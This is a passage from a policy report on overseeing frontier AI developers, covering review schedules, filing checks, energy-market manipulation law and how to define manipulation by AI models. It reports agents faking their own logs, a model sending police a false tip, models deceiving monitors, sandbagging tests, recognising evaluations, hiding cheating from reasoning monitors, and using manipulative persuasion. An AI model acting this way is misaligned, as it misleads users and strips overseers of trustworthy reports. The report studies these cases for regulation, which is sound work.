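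The other case at Anthropic concerns a report that was on time but understated how much the company's AI progress had sped up. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used internal data from Anthropic to estimate that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It also estimated that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review, METR found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated this acceleration.

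METR's finding shows why a regulator shouldn't rely on a developer's own estimate of its progress, even when the developer publishes it voluntarily and lets outsiders check it. Companies can find it hard to measure how much their own tools speed them up, and they may prefer a cautious estimate that doesn't trigger new duties. The finding doesn't show that anyone at Anthropic meant to mislead.

Other readers can't fully check METR's assessment either. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. That reason is plausible, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgment. Five days after the assessment, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its own safety policy. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed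 in current ones.

### How often to review

A review describes a company on one date and becomes less accurate as the company's models improve. If some measure of capability doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2^(m/4) over the m months between reviews.

| Time between reviews | Doublings | Growth between reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Three years | 9 | 512 times |
| One year | 3 | 8 times |
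| Six months | 1.5 | 2.8 times |
| Three months | 0.75 | 1.7 times |

Reviews every three years, which FERC requires of large electricity sellers, would be nearly useless at this pace. An annual audit like Illinois's would be better, but by the next audit the company's models would be eight times as capable by this measure.

Danger doesn't rise in step with such a measure. A model might improve for a year without becoming any more useful to a terrorist, and then become able to guide a beginner through making a pathogen. If it is equally likely to gain that ability at any time, regular reviews would detect it an average of half an interval later, even if the test always works. That delay would be 18 months with a three-year review, six months with an annual one and about six weeks with a quarterly one.

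The pace can also change, so a fixed interval that looks strict when Congress votes on it could be lax two years later. If the doubling time fell from four months to two, an annual review would span six doublings, or 64-fold growth, and a quarterly review would span as much growth as a six-monthly one did before. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, which suggests that this is a realistic concern.

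The law could avoid this problem by requiring a review when a developer uses much more computing to train a model, connects an internal model to the internet, or runs it with some of its safeguards turned down. For the July test, OpenAI had reduced its models' tendency to refuse cyber tasks, so the last requirement might have prompted a review before the break-in, while a regularly scheduled review would have come in time only by chance.

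The company usually knows about a change to its AI system before anyone else, and it decides whether the change is big enough to report. It could avoid reporting by making many small changes. The law can prevent this by measuring change since the last full review rather than since the last update. It can also use reporting triggers that leave records, such as the amount of computing used or access to new tools. Even then, the company could choose not to report.

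A quarterly filing could discourage companies from staying silent about changes and incidents. Each quarter, a senior officer would either report those since the last filing or sign a statement that there were none. The statement would take little work for a company with nothing to report. If investigators later found an unreported incident in the logs, they could show that the statement was false, which is easier than proving that an executive had misapplied a definition and stayed silent.

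The best arrangement is probably a short filing every quarter, a full review at least once a year, and an earlier review whenever a listed change occurs. Five developers would send 20 quarterly filings a year. If two examiners spent two weeks on each, the work would take 80 person-weeks, or only about two full-time staff. Full reviews would need many more people, so the quarterly filings would help the agency decide where to send reviewers.

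### Ways to check a filing

A signature makes one person responsible for finding out whether a report is true. Chief executives of listed companies already certify their companies' accounts. The FRONTIER Act would require the lead auditor to certify the results of the yearly audit, and the lead assessor at an independent verification organization to certify that its report is accurate and leaves out nothing material. The developer's chief executive should sign as well, because assessors can vouch only for what the company has let them see.

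The bill's ban on false statements doesn't cover incident reports or summaries of internal use, although these go to the government in confidence and nobody outside can challenge them. A general federal law already makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully lie to a federal agency, but it doesn't cover careless errors.

Records let an investigator compare a filing with what happened. The FRONTIER Act would require companies to keep the full audit report for as long as one of their frontier models is in use, plus five years. Neither that rule nor SB 53's five-year rule for redacted text covers the detailed logs of what a model did, which would be the best evidence after an incident like the one at Hugging Face. Wei and Heim note that companies sometimes write down less when they fear lawsuits, so a law should specify which records to create as well as how long to keep them. Because OpenAI's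 agents faked some of their own logs, developers would also need to store a copy of the logs where their models can't alter it.

A good log is no use if nobody outside the company knows to ask for it. Employees may know about it, but they need protection if they are to speak up. Newsom's advisers want to extend SB 53's narrow whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees, according to CalMatters. This would help because companies hire outsiders for some of their testing, and people often feel freer to speak once they have left. The FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower protection, so an employee who sends the government a confidential report under the bill could lose her job for it. An earlier draft did include protection, according to the Canary Institute's essay.

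California's reporting portal accepts confidential reports from the public as well as from developers, according to the Cal OES website. A report from Hugging Face or the Philadelphia police could therefore reach the state even if the developer sent nothing. But SB 53 requires an incident report to include only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened, according to the text on CounselStack. An official would need to ask a lot of questions before deciding what to do.

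Moran's bill would let the Secretary of Commerce inspect records and summon witnesses to check whether a company had complied with its reporting duties. The Canary Institute's essay criticises the FRONTIER Act for creating an office to receive reports but no investigators, unlike the National Transportation Safety Board, which can compel evidence after an aviation crash. The FRONTIER Act would partly fill this gap by giving licensed assessors access to the largest developers. For smaller frontier developers, the Under Secretary would have little more than the company's own account.

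The terms of outside access also limit what investigators can find. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another research group, investigate the Hugging Face break-in, but only events between June 26 and July 13. According to Mission Local, the investigators also agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it had responded. Their report could therefore cover what the agents did, but not what the company had known in May. METR staff member Rif Saurous told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies so that they are invited back. The FRONTIER Act wouldn't remove that pressure, but it would require assessors to describe in their reports any material limits on what they could see.

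Companies have good reasons to redact some material from what they publish, including descriptions of a model's most dangerous abilities and the weak points in its safeguards. They have much less reason to withhold it from a regulator that can protect it. SB 53 lets a company keep the unredacted text to itself unless an investigator asks for it. The FRONTIER Act would require the company to send that text to the Under Secretary automatically, so an official could see at once whether a redaction covered a trade secret or an embarrassing test result.

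The same should apply to outside assessments. Newsom's advisers propose that licensed assessors give the state their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. If such a rule had covered METR's work at Anthropic, the company could still have kept the sensitive evidence from its rivals, but a government expert could have read it and judged whether METR was right.

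## How market law defines manipulation

In the summer of 2000, Enron owned 62 percent of the rights to send power south on Path 26, one of the two main links between northern and southern California. When traders scheduled more power over the link than it could carry, the grid operator charged a congestion fee, and the owners of the rights received much of the money. Enron therefore earned more when the link was congested. FERC's *Price Manipulation in Western Markets* (2003) describes a scheme called load shift, in which Enron tried to create congestion by misreporting where its customers were.

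Suppose Enron overstates its customers' demand in the south by 100 megawatts and understates it in the north by the same amount. The grid operator has to plan for another 100 megawatts flowing south, even though Californians are using the same amount of electricity as before. If this raises the fee for using the line from $5 to $10 per megawatt-hour, Enron pays $1,000 an hour for power it will never send. But its rights to 1,000 megawatts bring in $10,000 an hour instead of $5,000, so it gains $4,000 an hour overall.

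Enron paid $3.6 million for the rights and collected about $33 million from them in July and August. The false schedules probably added little to that, because two big utilities often set the fee and Enron generally couldn't change it. FERC's staff still considered load shift a clear attempt to manipulate prices.

A regulator can ban such a scheme specifically, and that worked once in California. Enron had been scheduling exports, collecting payments for relieving congestion, and then cancelling the exports. *Analysis of Trading and Scheduling Strategies Described in Enron Memos* (2002), by the state's grid operator, CAISO, found that Enron earned $54,000 this way on three days in June and July 2000. CAISO banned the practice on July 21, and it stopped.

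But Enron had other ways to collect the same payments. In one, which its traders called Death Star, it scheduled power around a loop that began and ended in the same place. According to CBS News, Enron's lawyers wrote that this got the company paid "without actually moving any energy or relieving any congestion". The operator's analysts traced about $484,000 of Enron's congestion income to schedules that fit this pattern.

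Officials couldn't easily say which schemes were lies and which exploited bad rules. According to the Los Angeles Times' *FERC Says Enron Exploited Loopholes*, FERC first listed Enron's Death Star scheme among nine strategies that took advantage of flaws in the market's design. Its staff later described the same transactions as imaginary ones that fooled the operator's software. In 2005 Congress banned manipulation in general terms, which avoided the need for such a list.

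### What FERC has to prove

The Energy Policy Act of 2005 forbids "any entity" to use a manipulative or deceptive device in connection with the energy sales that FERC regulates. FERC's *Prohibition of Energy Market Manipulation* (2006), also known as Order No. 670, put the ban into effect. The electricity version is section 1c.2 of FERC's regulations. FERC must prove three things:

- the company used a fraudulent scheme, made a materially false statement, left out a material fact it had a duty to disclose, or did business in a way that operates as a fraud;
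- it acted with scienter;
- its conduct was connected to a transaction that FERC regulates.

FERC defines fraud broadly, as any action "for the purpose of impairing, obstructing or defeating a well-functioning market". A company can therefore commit fraud through its trades without saying anything false. But the rule doesn't require companies to volunteer information. A utility that urgently needs power because its plant has failed can still bargain without telling the seller about the failure.

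The manipulation rule requires scienter, which includes recklessness but not carelessness. It is therefore narrower than section 35.41(b), FERC's separate rule on accurate communications, which a company can break just by failing to check its figures.

The connection requirement limits FERC to the markets that Congress authorized it to regulate. FERC doesn't regulate retail sales, but a company making one can still break the rule if it tries to move an auction price that wholesale buyers also pay. FERC fined Brian Hunter, a hedge fund trader, over natural gas futures, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2013 that only the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) could bring that case.

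FERC doesn't have to show that the deception worked, that anyone relied on it or that anyone lost money. Load shift would probably break this rule even though it mostly failed, because Enron knowingly filed false schedules to raise a fee.

### Two older tests

FERC copied its rule from Rule 10b-5, the general ban on securities fraud that the SEC adopted in 1942. Milton Freeman, the SEC lawyer who drafted it, later recalled that the president of a Boston company had been telling shareholders the business was doing badly while buying up their shares. Existing law dealt mainly with fraud by sellers, so Freeman wrote a rule that covered buyers too. The commissioners approved it with almost no discussion.

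The 2005 act required FERC to give "manipulative or deceptive device" the same meaning as in the securities statute behind Rule 10b-5. FERC therefore inherited decades of court decisions, including a 1976 Supreme Court ruling that the words cover knowing or intentional misconduct but not negligence. The Supreme Court has never decided whether recklessness is enough, but federal appeals courts have accepted it in some form.

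Under the older test in commodities law, by contrast, the CFTC must prove that an artificial price existed and that the accused was able to move the price, meant to make it artificial, and did so. An artificial price is roughly one that doesn't reflect genuine supply and demand, so the agency's economists have to estimate what the price would otherwise have been. Load shift usually wouldn't count as manipulation under this test because the fee didn't move, although the CFTC can also bring a case for attempted manipulation.

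The older test was very hard to meet. In 2010 Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, said it had produced one successful prosecution in 35 years. *A Framework for the Analysis of Market Manipulation* (Ledgerwood and Carpenter, 2012) identifies that case as the one against Anthony DiPlacido, a broker who deliberately overpaid for electricity futures to push up their closing price. Later in 2010 Congress gave the CFTC a fraud rule modelled on Rule 10b-5, and the agency kept the older test alongside it.

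### The European test

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation, which covers financial markets, treats a trade or an order as manipulation if it gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price. REMIT, the EU's regulation on wholesale energy markets, has a similar definition. Under both, a regulator doesn't have to prove that the trader meant to mislead anyone. But spreading false information counts as manipulation only if the person knew, or ought to have known, that it was false.

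Under the Market Abuse Regulation, traders can defend themselves by showing that they had legitimate reasons and followed a practice the regulator accepts. A separate EU directive requires countries to make manipulation a crime, but that requirement covers only serious manipulation that is intentional.

A British case shows the difference. In 2014 Paul Walter, a bond trader in London, repeatedly raised his bid for Dutch government bonds. Other firms' algorithms copied him, and he then sold to them at the higher price and cancelled his own bid. The Financial Conduct Authority fined him in 2017 under the law that then implemented the EU's rules. It treated him as negligent rather than dishonest, and FERC's rule would not cover negligence alone.

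| | FERC's rule and Rule 10b-5 | Older commodities test | EU rules on misleading trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the accused did | Deceived someone, by words or conduct | Caused an artificial price | Gave a false or misleading signal, or fixed an artificial price |
| State of mind | Intent or recklessness | Intent to create an artificial price | None required |
| Must the price have moved? | No | Yes, except for an attempt | No, if the signal was likely to mislead |

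Intent often matters even under the European test, which looks much easier to enforce. A pension fund that sells $1 billion of shares sends a strong and true signal that someone wants to sell. If a trader places an equally large order and cancels it a second later, the signal is false only if the trader never wanted the order to go through. Even if the regulator does not have to prove intent as a separate element, it will often need evidence of intent to show that the signal was false.

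*Defining Market Manipulation in a Post-REMIT World* (Ledgerwood, Harris and colleagues, 2011) raises the concern that companies could face spurious prosecutions for legitimate hedging, which means trading to reduce an existing risk. Such prosecutions are more likely under a test based on effects, because an honest company can't use its state of mind as a complete defence.

### Trigger, target and link

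Shaun Ledgerwood and Paul Carpenter, economists at the consulting firm Brattle, suggest a way to distinguish manipulation from ordinary trading under both American tests. They divide a scheme into a trigger, a target and a nexus. The trigger is the act that moves the price, the target is whatever the trader owns that gains from the move, and the nexus is the link between them, usually the price itself.

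In the load-shift example, the trigger is the false schedule, which costs Enron $1,000 an hour. The target is its transmission rights, which earn an extra $5,000, and the link is the congestion fee.

Ledgerwood and Carpenter are most interested in triggers that look like normal trades but on which the trader loses money deliberately. Other traders assume that someone who pays a high price thinks the asset is worth it, so a deliberate overpayment misinforms them. The overpayment also affects the price, even if the trader has only a small share of the market. Hunter's fund, Amaranth, bought natural gas futures and sold them at a loss during the half-hour that set their final price. It held much larger positions elsewhere that gained as the price fell.

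The framework also helps to clear innocent companies. A gas producer that needs cash by Friday may sell at a loss, but if it owns nothing that gains from a lower price, the sale has no target. Without the framework, investigators would have to judge the sale by the loss alone.

Even so, the scheme doesn't prove what a trader was thinking. A trader can nearly always offer some explanation for a loss, and may hold the target through private contracts that investigators can't see. Ledgerwood and Carpenter concede that trading data alone may not be enough without emails, recordings or a whistleblower.

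### JPMorgan's permitted bids

Grid operators in organised electricity markets use software to choose, a day ahead, which power plants will run. If a chosen plant earns less at market prices than its bid, the operator pays the owner the difference. These make-whole payments protect owners who bid honestly and whose plants are chosen when prices are low.

JPMorgan controlled some old gas plants in southern California that usually cost more to run than they could earn in the market. FERC's *In Re Make-Whole Payments and Related Bidding Strategies* (2013) describes how the bank made them profitable. JPMorgan bid about $90 each for the first 91 megawatt-hours from one plant, which was the least the plant could reliably produce. That bid was twice the estimated cost, the most the market's rules allowed. For anything above that amount, JPMorgan bid minus $30, the lowest price allowed, which meant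 it offered to pay the operator $30 for every extra megawatt-hour the operator took.

If the plant could produce another 120 megawatt-hours, the package would average about $22 per megawatt-hour. Market prices averaged $30 to $35, so the package looked cheap and the software accepted it. On the day, JPMorgan bid in a way that often led the operator to cut the plant back to its minimum. The bank then produced little or none of the power it had offered at minus $30, but it was still entitled to $90 per megawatt-hour for the rest.

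On September 22, 2010, one plant earned $71,962 at market prices and cost $106,567 to run. The operator then gave the plant $159,987 in make-whole payments, which turned a loss of $34,605 into a profit of $125,382.

Each of these bids was within the price limits, but FERC's enforcement staff determined that they were fraudulent because they "falsely appeared economic" to the software. JPMorgan settled, admitting the facts but neither admitting nor denying that it had broken the rule, so no court decided whether the staff were right. The case also included conduct that the market's rules did forbid. JPMorgan told the Midwestern grid operator that a plant had to run for at least 20 hours at a time, when it needed only four.

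Ledgerwood and Carpenter's terms fit the California bids well. The trigger was the bid at minus $30, which made no sense on its own, and the target was the make-whole payment. The link was the software's method of choosing plants, not a market price. Ledgerwood and Carpenter focus mainly on prices, but they allow for other links, such as trading volume.

A bid of minus $30 can be honest, since an owner might pay to keep a plant running overnight if stopping and restarting it would cost more. Another company could submit the same bid as part of a fraud, and a rule based only on the bid would have to treat both companies alike.

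### Is the rule too vague to obey?

When FERC proposed the rule, FirstEnergy, an electric utility, called it vague and overly broad, and other energy companies asked for examples of what they could and couldn't do. FERC's 2003 rules already included a partial list of banned practices: sham trades that cancel each other out, deals based on false information, artificial congestion and collusion. Some companies wanted to keep that list. FERC replied that everything on it was still illegal under the new rule, and FERC (2006) then removed the 2003 rules from sellers' tariffs.

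FERC's main argument was that nobody can list every form of manipulation in advance. It had written in 2004 that a regulator limited to specific bans would "continually fight the last war". JPMorgan's conduct is good evidence for this. The bank used 12 bidding strategies and began ten of them after FERC's staff started investigating. Its bids prompted grid operators to ask FERC for five rule changes in 2011 and 2012, four of them as emergencies. A regulator limited to specific bans would have had to close each gap after the money had been paid out.

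FERC also argued that companies could learn what was prohibited from decades of decisions under Rule 10b-5. This argument is less convincing because federal courts still disagree on whether trading alone, without any false statement, can ever be manipulation, according to *Stock Market Manipulation and Its Regulation*. Evans, in *Regulating Electricity-Market Manipulation*, argues that FERC's rule covers only fraud and that FERC strains its wording to reach other kinds of manipulation. But the judge in a later case about gaming a power market largely accepted FERC's broad view after defendants argued that their conduct wasn't fraud, according to Akin Gump's *Federal Court Upholds FERC's Expansive Use of Anti-Market Manipulation Rule*.

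The rule can also be too narrow. KeySpan, a New York power company, made a financial deal that rewarded it for bidding high. FERC's staff found no manipulation, because the company had not deceived anyone and its bids followed approved rules. The Justice Department then pursued KeySpan under antitrust law, and the company agreed to pay $12 million. Congress or FERC would need a separate rule to cover companies that openly use their market power.

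For honest companies, the hardest cases arise when officials tolerate false statements. During the California electricity crisis, Enron and others scheduled power for customers who didn't exist so that they could sell it at the last minute. The scheme, known as Fat Boy, partly made up for big utilities that were understating their needs. Some companies told FERC's staff that the grid operator had helped them do this, and one said the operator had created an artificial delivery point for it. The staff still concluded that the schedules were deliberately false.

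FERC's 2006 rule offers companies some protection. FERC presumes that a company hasn't broken the rule if approved market rules explicitly contemplate what it did, and a company can argue in its defence that the grid operator told it to act. FERC could also have kept its old list as examples and stated that the list was incomplete. That would have given companies clearer guidance without limiting the general ban.

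### When an algorithm trades

When a program places the trades, courts look for intent in the people who designed or used it. Michael Coscia, a commodities trader, hired a programmer in 2011 to build software for spoofing, the legal term for placing orders with the intent to cancel them. The software placed a small order that Coscia wanted filled and large orders on the other side to move the price, then cancelled the large ones within a fraction of a second.

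The programmer testified that Coscia had wanted the large orders to work "like a decoy". The trading records supported this. On one exchange, about 36 percent of Coscia's small orders led to a trade, compared with 0.08 percent of the large ones. A jury convicted him in 2015. A federal appeals court upheld the verdict in 2017 and rejected his argument that the ban on spoofing was too vague.

Intent is harder to prove when one person builds the software and another uses it. Prosecutors charged Jitesh Thakkar, a programmer, with helping a London trader who had already pleaded guilty to spoofing. Thakkar had written the trader's program, but prosecutors couldn't persuade the jury that he shared the trader's purpose. In 2019 the judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy, the jury couldn't agree on the other charges, and prosecutors dropped the case.

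Regulators can also infer intent from what a company does after it sees the results. FERC's staff relied partly on daily reports that showed JPMorgan how the market software had responded to its bids. The bank tested its strategies, could usually predict the payments, and kept using them. The same reasoning could apply to a firm whose program starts sending misleading orders that nobody planned. The first day's orders might be an accident, but if the firm reads the logs and leaves the program running for a month, it is at least arguably reckless.

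European regulators have more options. They can treat a program's orders as manipulation because of the signals those orders give, even if a coding error caused them. EU financial law also requires algorithmic trading firms to have controls that stop their systems from being used for market abuse, and a 2024 revision of REMIT imposed similar duties on energy traders. A regulator can therefore penalise a firm for poor controls without showing what anyone intended by a particular trade.

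A Singapore case, *Quoine v B2C2*, addressed whose state of mind counts when a program trades, although it concerned a contract and not manipulation. In 2017 a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange led B2C2's software to sell ether for about 250 times its market price. The exchange reversed the trades, arguing that they were void because B2C2 had known the other side was making a mistake. In 2020 Singapore's highest court ruled for B2C2, holding that the relevant knowledge was the programmer's, from writing the software up to the moment of the trades.

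That reasoning depended on the software being deterministic, meaning it did only what its programmer had told it to do. The trial judge noted that the law might have to be different for an artificial intelligence that could be said to have a mind of its own.

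## How manipulation should be defined when a model acts

A court can look for a trading program's purpose in its programmer's mind because the program does only what the programmer told it to do. But an AI agent often finds its own way to reach a goal. A phone company might tell a sales agent to sign up as many customers as possible, and the agent might discover that more people sign up when it doesn't mention a monthly fee. Customers would then lose money to a deception that nobody at the company planned or perhaps even noticed.

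The table separates four kinds of conduct that can be called "manipulation" when AI is involved, because each misleads different people and comes under different law.

| Conduct | Whom it misleads | Closest existing rule | Role of intent in that rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model influences its users | Customers, voters, patients | Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act | A distorting effect can be enough |
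| A model misleads its developer or assessors | People who test or monitor the model | Duty to report some deception, in SB 53 and similar laws | The model must act "to subvert" controls or monitoring |
| A model distorts a market or other outside process | Traders, grid operators, public agencies | Market manipulation law | Usually required in the US; not required for misleading trades in the EU |
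| A developer misleads the regulator | Officials and other readers of filings | SB 53's ban on misleading statements | None to prove, but reasonable good faith is a defence |

### Models that influence their users

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act has banned companies from selling or using an AI system that meets all of these conditions:

- it uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones;
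- its objective or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
- it thereby causes someone to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken;
- that decision causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

Because an effect is enough, an enforcer doesn't have to prove that anyone at the company wanted to distort behaviour. The word "purposefully" seems to require intent, but the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 mostly avoid this problem by looking at what a technique objectively does. They also accept that a system may learn to manipulate in training without anyone intending it. While the Act was still a draft, *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) suggested using incentives, intent and covertness to identify purposeful techniques. This approach would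 cover a systematic pattern of manipulation but not a chance event.

The requirement of significant harm excludes manipulation that harms each person only slightly. A hidden fee of $12 a month costs a customer $144 a year, which probably isn't significant harm to most people. If a million customers pay it, they lose $144 million a year in total. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that minor harm to individuals may add up to large harm to society.

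*Unveiling Hidden Assumptions* (Boine, 2025) argues that the ban is too narrow because EU law relies on flawed assumptions about human rationality and free will. A companion chatbot could make a lonely user dependent on it over many months without clearly impairing any one decision. The Act's test works better for a misleading sales pitch, which involves a particular decision to examine.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models uses the term "harmful manipulation" for the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour across large populations or among people who make high-stakes decisions. It is one of four risks that signatories to the code's safety chapter must assess, along with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Google DeepMind's safety framework has a similar threshold, which a model reaches if it could systematically and substantially change what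 people believe and do in high-stakes settings, and severe harm could reasonably follow.

Both definitions concern what a model could do. A model may cross DeepMind's threshold without having manipulated anyone, and the right response to crossing it is to add safeguards. A rule that punishes companies needs to define manipulation by what the model did.

### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

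Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, reviewed the existing definitions and found that they depend on four criteria.

A system has an incentive to manipulate if manipulation would increase the reward it receives in training. For example, a video service that rewards its recommendation system for viewing time gives that system an incentive to make viewers dependent. Analysts can diagram the system's choices, their effects and its reward to check whether the system could increase its reward by changing the user. But a system may never act on an incentive, and it can manipulate people without one. A language model may copy manipulative sales talk simply because its training data contained a lot of it.

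Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends to do something if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour will affect some objective. They make no claim about whether a model has a mind. Henry Ashton, a co-author of the paper, gives a more exact definition, in which a system intends a result if it had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause the result, and benefited from it. Foresight is the hardest of these conditions to check, because nobody can easily tell what a language model expects to happen.

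Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Researchers can ask people whether they were aware of it, but the question may prompt them to say they noticed something. Some manipulation is also quite open. A chatbot that tells a user how hurt it will be if she logs off hides very little, but the guilt may still keep her online. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman accept covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warn that relying on it sometimes backfires.

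Identifying harm requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. This is difficult because people change their minds all the time, often for the better, and a news service is supposed to update its readers' beliefs. Some manipulation may also be beneficial. When a government registers people as organ donors unless they opt out, many more people stay registered, partly through inertia. Carroll and colleagues note that one could still object that this bypasses people's judgment.

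Enforcers will probably find incentive the easiest criterion to prove, because a developer's records should show what it rewarded in training. Proof of an incentive doesn't establish that the model manipulated anyone, but investigators can use it to decide where to look.

### What experiments on people have measured

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind define manipulation as persuasion that bypasses a person's ability to reason. They ran nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. Google has since released newer models.

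Participants first rated their view of a public policy, two investment funds or two health supplements on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read cards that favoured one side. The others had at least five exchanges with the model, which had a hidden goal of moving their view in one direction. The researchers told the model to use particular manipulative tactics in about half of these conversations. In the other half, they told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant.

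Afterwards, participants gave their view again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or donating part of a bonus to a campaign group. The researchers later explained that the group was fictitious.

For the policy conversations, the researchers used another AI model to check each response for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt or fear, false promises and false urgency. When Gemini was told to manipulate, 30.3 percent of its responses contained at least one of these tactics. When it was told not to deceive, 8.8 percent still did. Gemini wasn't necessarily disobeying, since an appeal to fear can be truthful.

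More tactics didn't reliably produce more influence:

- On public policy, both sets of instructions changed views more than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two.
- On investments, the instructions to manipulate worked better at strengthening views that people already leaned towards. They worked no better at reversing views or getting people to invest part of a bonus.
- On health, the instructions to manipulate reversed more views than the cards or the other instructions. The model with instructions not to deceive did worse than the cards at strengthening views.

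A ban on manipulative tactics would therefore apply to different conversations from a ban on excessive influence. In the policy experiments, a ban on tactics would cover more than three times as many responses under one set of instructions as under the other, while a ban on influence would treat the two sets about equally. Participants in India also responded significantly differently from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a developer that tests only on Americans may learn little about its model's influence elsewhere.

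These experiments counted every change of mind, including changes that came from good arguments. Other research suggests that models persuade largely by giving information, or what looks like information. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on 76,977 people in Britain. Training a model to persuade increased its influence by up to 51 percent, and changing its instructions did so by up to 27 percent. Tailoring arguments to the individual made much less difference. The methods that made models more persuasive worked largely by getting them to make more factual claims, but also made those claims less accurate.

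Hause Lin and colleagues found something similar among voters in the United States, Canada and Poland in *Persuading Voters Using Human–AI Dialogues* (2025). In the American experiment, a conversation with a model that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. The models persuaded people mainly by presenting relevant facts and evidence.

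The law should define manipulation by a model as giving people a false picture of something that matters to their decision. This would cover a model that persuades people with a stream of plausible but partly false claims, which a definition based on emotional tactics would miss. A definition based on influence alone would be too broad, because it would also cover a model that persuades people with true claims. Testing for a false picture would leave out some emotional pressure, which legislators might want to cover separately for children or for companion chatbots.

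### Models that mislead their developers

The original FRONTIER Act repeats almost word for word SB 53's duty to report a model that deceives its developer, as the bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives and AGORA's copy of the California law show. Both apply when a model uses deception to subvert the developer's "controls or monitoring", but not in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. The Future of Privacy Forum noted that an earlier draft of the federal bill, released in June 2026, left the clause out.

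Both texts require the developer to report such deception but do not forbid it. This is sensible, because a company fined whenever it discovered a deceptive model would have a good reason not to look for one.

The exclusion for designed evaluations has a similar purpose. Developers give models opportunities to deceive them to see what the models will do. Without the exclusion, a company that saw deception in 1,000 such tests might have to file 1,000 incident reports with the state, which it could avoid by not running the tests. But the exclusion also hides important results. If a model tried to disable its monitoring in 40 percent of these tests, officials would surely want to know before it did so outside testing. The developer could report totals from these tests in a regular filing instead of reporting each one as an incident.

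Models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is limited evidence of how they will behave elsewhere.

The clause also covers only deception of the developer. If a model answered its developer's questions honestly but misled a government tester or a licensed assessor, the developer could argue that it had nothing to report. It is also unclear whether an ordinary test of a model's abilities counts as "controls or monitoring". If a model deliberately did badly on a biology test, a company could argue that it had misled its examiners but had not subverted any control.

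An earlier Senate bill is broader on both points. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would treat "scheming behavior" as an adverse incident, including deceiving human operators or hiding true capabilities. An assessor running a test could well count as an operator, and a deliberately low score clearly hides a capability.

### Markets, public agencies and selected results

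The owner of a power plant might tell an AI agent to earn as much as it can in daily electricity auctions. After thousands of bids, the agent might start bidding the way JPMorgan did in California, though none of the owner's traders had thought of it. FERC would have to find that the people who ran the agent acted intentionally or recklessly, but a European regulator could act on the misleading bids alone.

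Market law doesn't protect other processes that people rely on. An AI agent could send a public agency thousands of invented comments on a proposed rule, or send the police a false tip, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did in Philadelphia. A general rule for AI would have to cover false information sent to public bodies as well as false signals to traders.

A developer can mislead a regulator without reporting a false number, and without any deception by the model, because test results vary from one run to the next. Suppose any score above 20 on a test of hacking ability counts as dangerous, and a model scores 20 or less in only 30 percent of runs. If the developer runs the test ten times, the chance of at least one score of 20 or less is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 percent. The developer can then truthfully report that score and leave out the other nine.

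Chatbot Arena, a popular public ranking, let some developers select results in this way by testing models privately and choosing which scores to make public. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models there before it released Llama 4. A high rank mostly affects marketing, but a developer has at least as much reason to choose among safety results if a bad one could delay a release.

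Both American texts could cover the reporting of a selected result. SB 53 bans misleading statements as well as false ones, and the House bill would forbid a developer to knowingly "convey a false impression" in its report on a new model. The bill would also require that report to include information on "each assessment" of catastrophic risk and its results. A company might argue that ten runs make up a single assessment. Regulators could prevent selective reporting by requiring the number of runs, the full range of scores and a reason for leaving any of them out.

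A California Assembly committee analysis lists SB 53's good-faith exemption among several amendments that narrowed the bill. The exemption might protect a company that assigns testing and reporting to different employees. If testers pass only the best score to the employee who writes the report, she may sincerely believe it is typical. The company's defence should then depend on what the testers knew and whether it was reasonable for her to rely on a single score.

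### Why a model's written reasoning is weak evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If an AI sales agent wrote "the customer may leave if I mention the fee" and then didn't mention it, a prosecutor could present that sentence as evidence, much like an incriminating email from an Enron trader.

Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) gives a good reason for caution. In one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to what a model wrote in its reasoning. The model's open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but this didn't mean it took fewer. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. Google used the accident to explain why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. In an earlier OpenAI experiment, described in *Monitoring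 Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues penalised a model for reasoning that revealed plans to cheat on coding tasks. The model learned to hide its intent and kept cheating.

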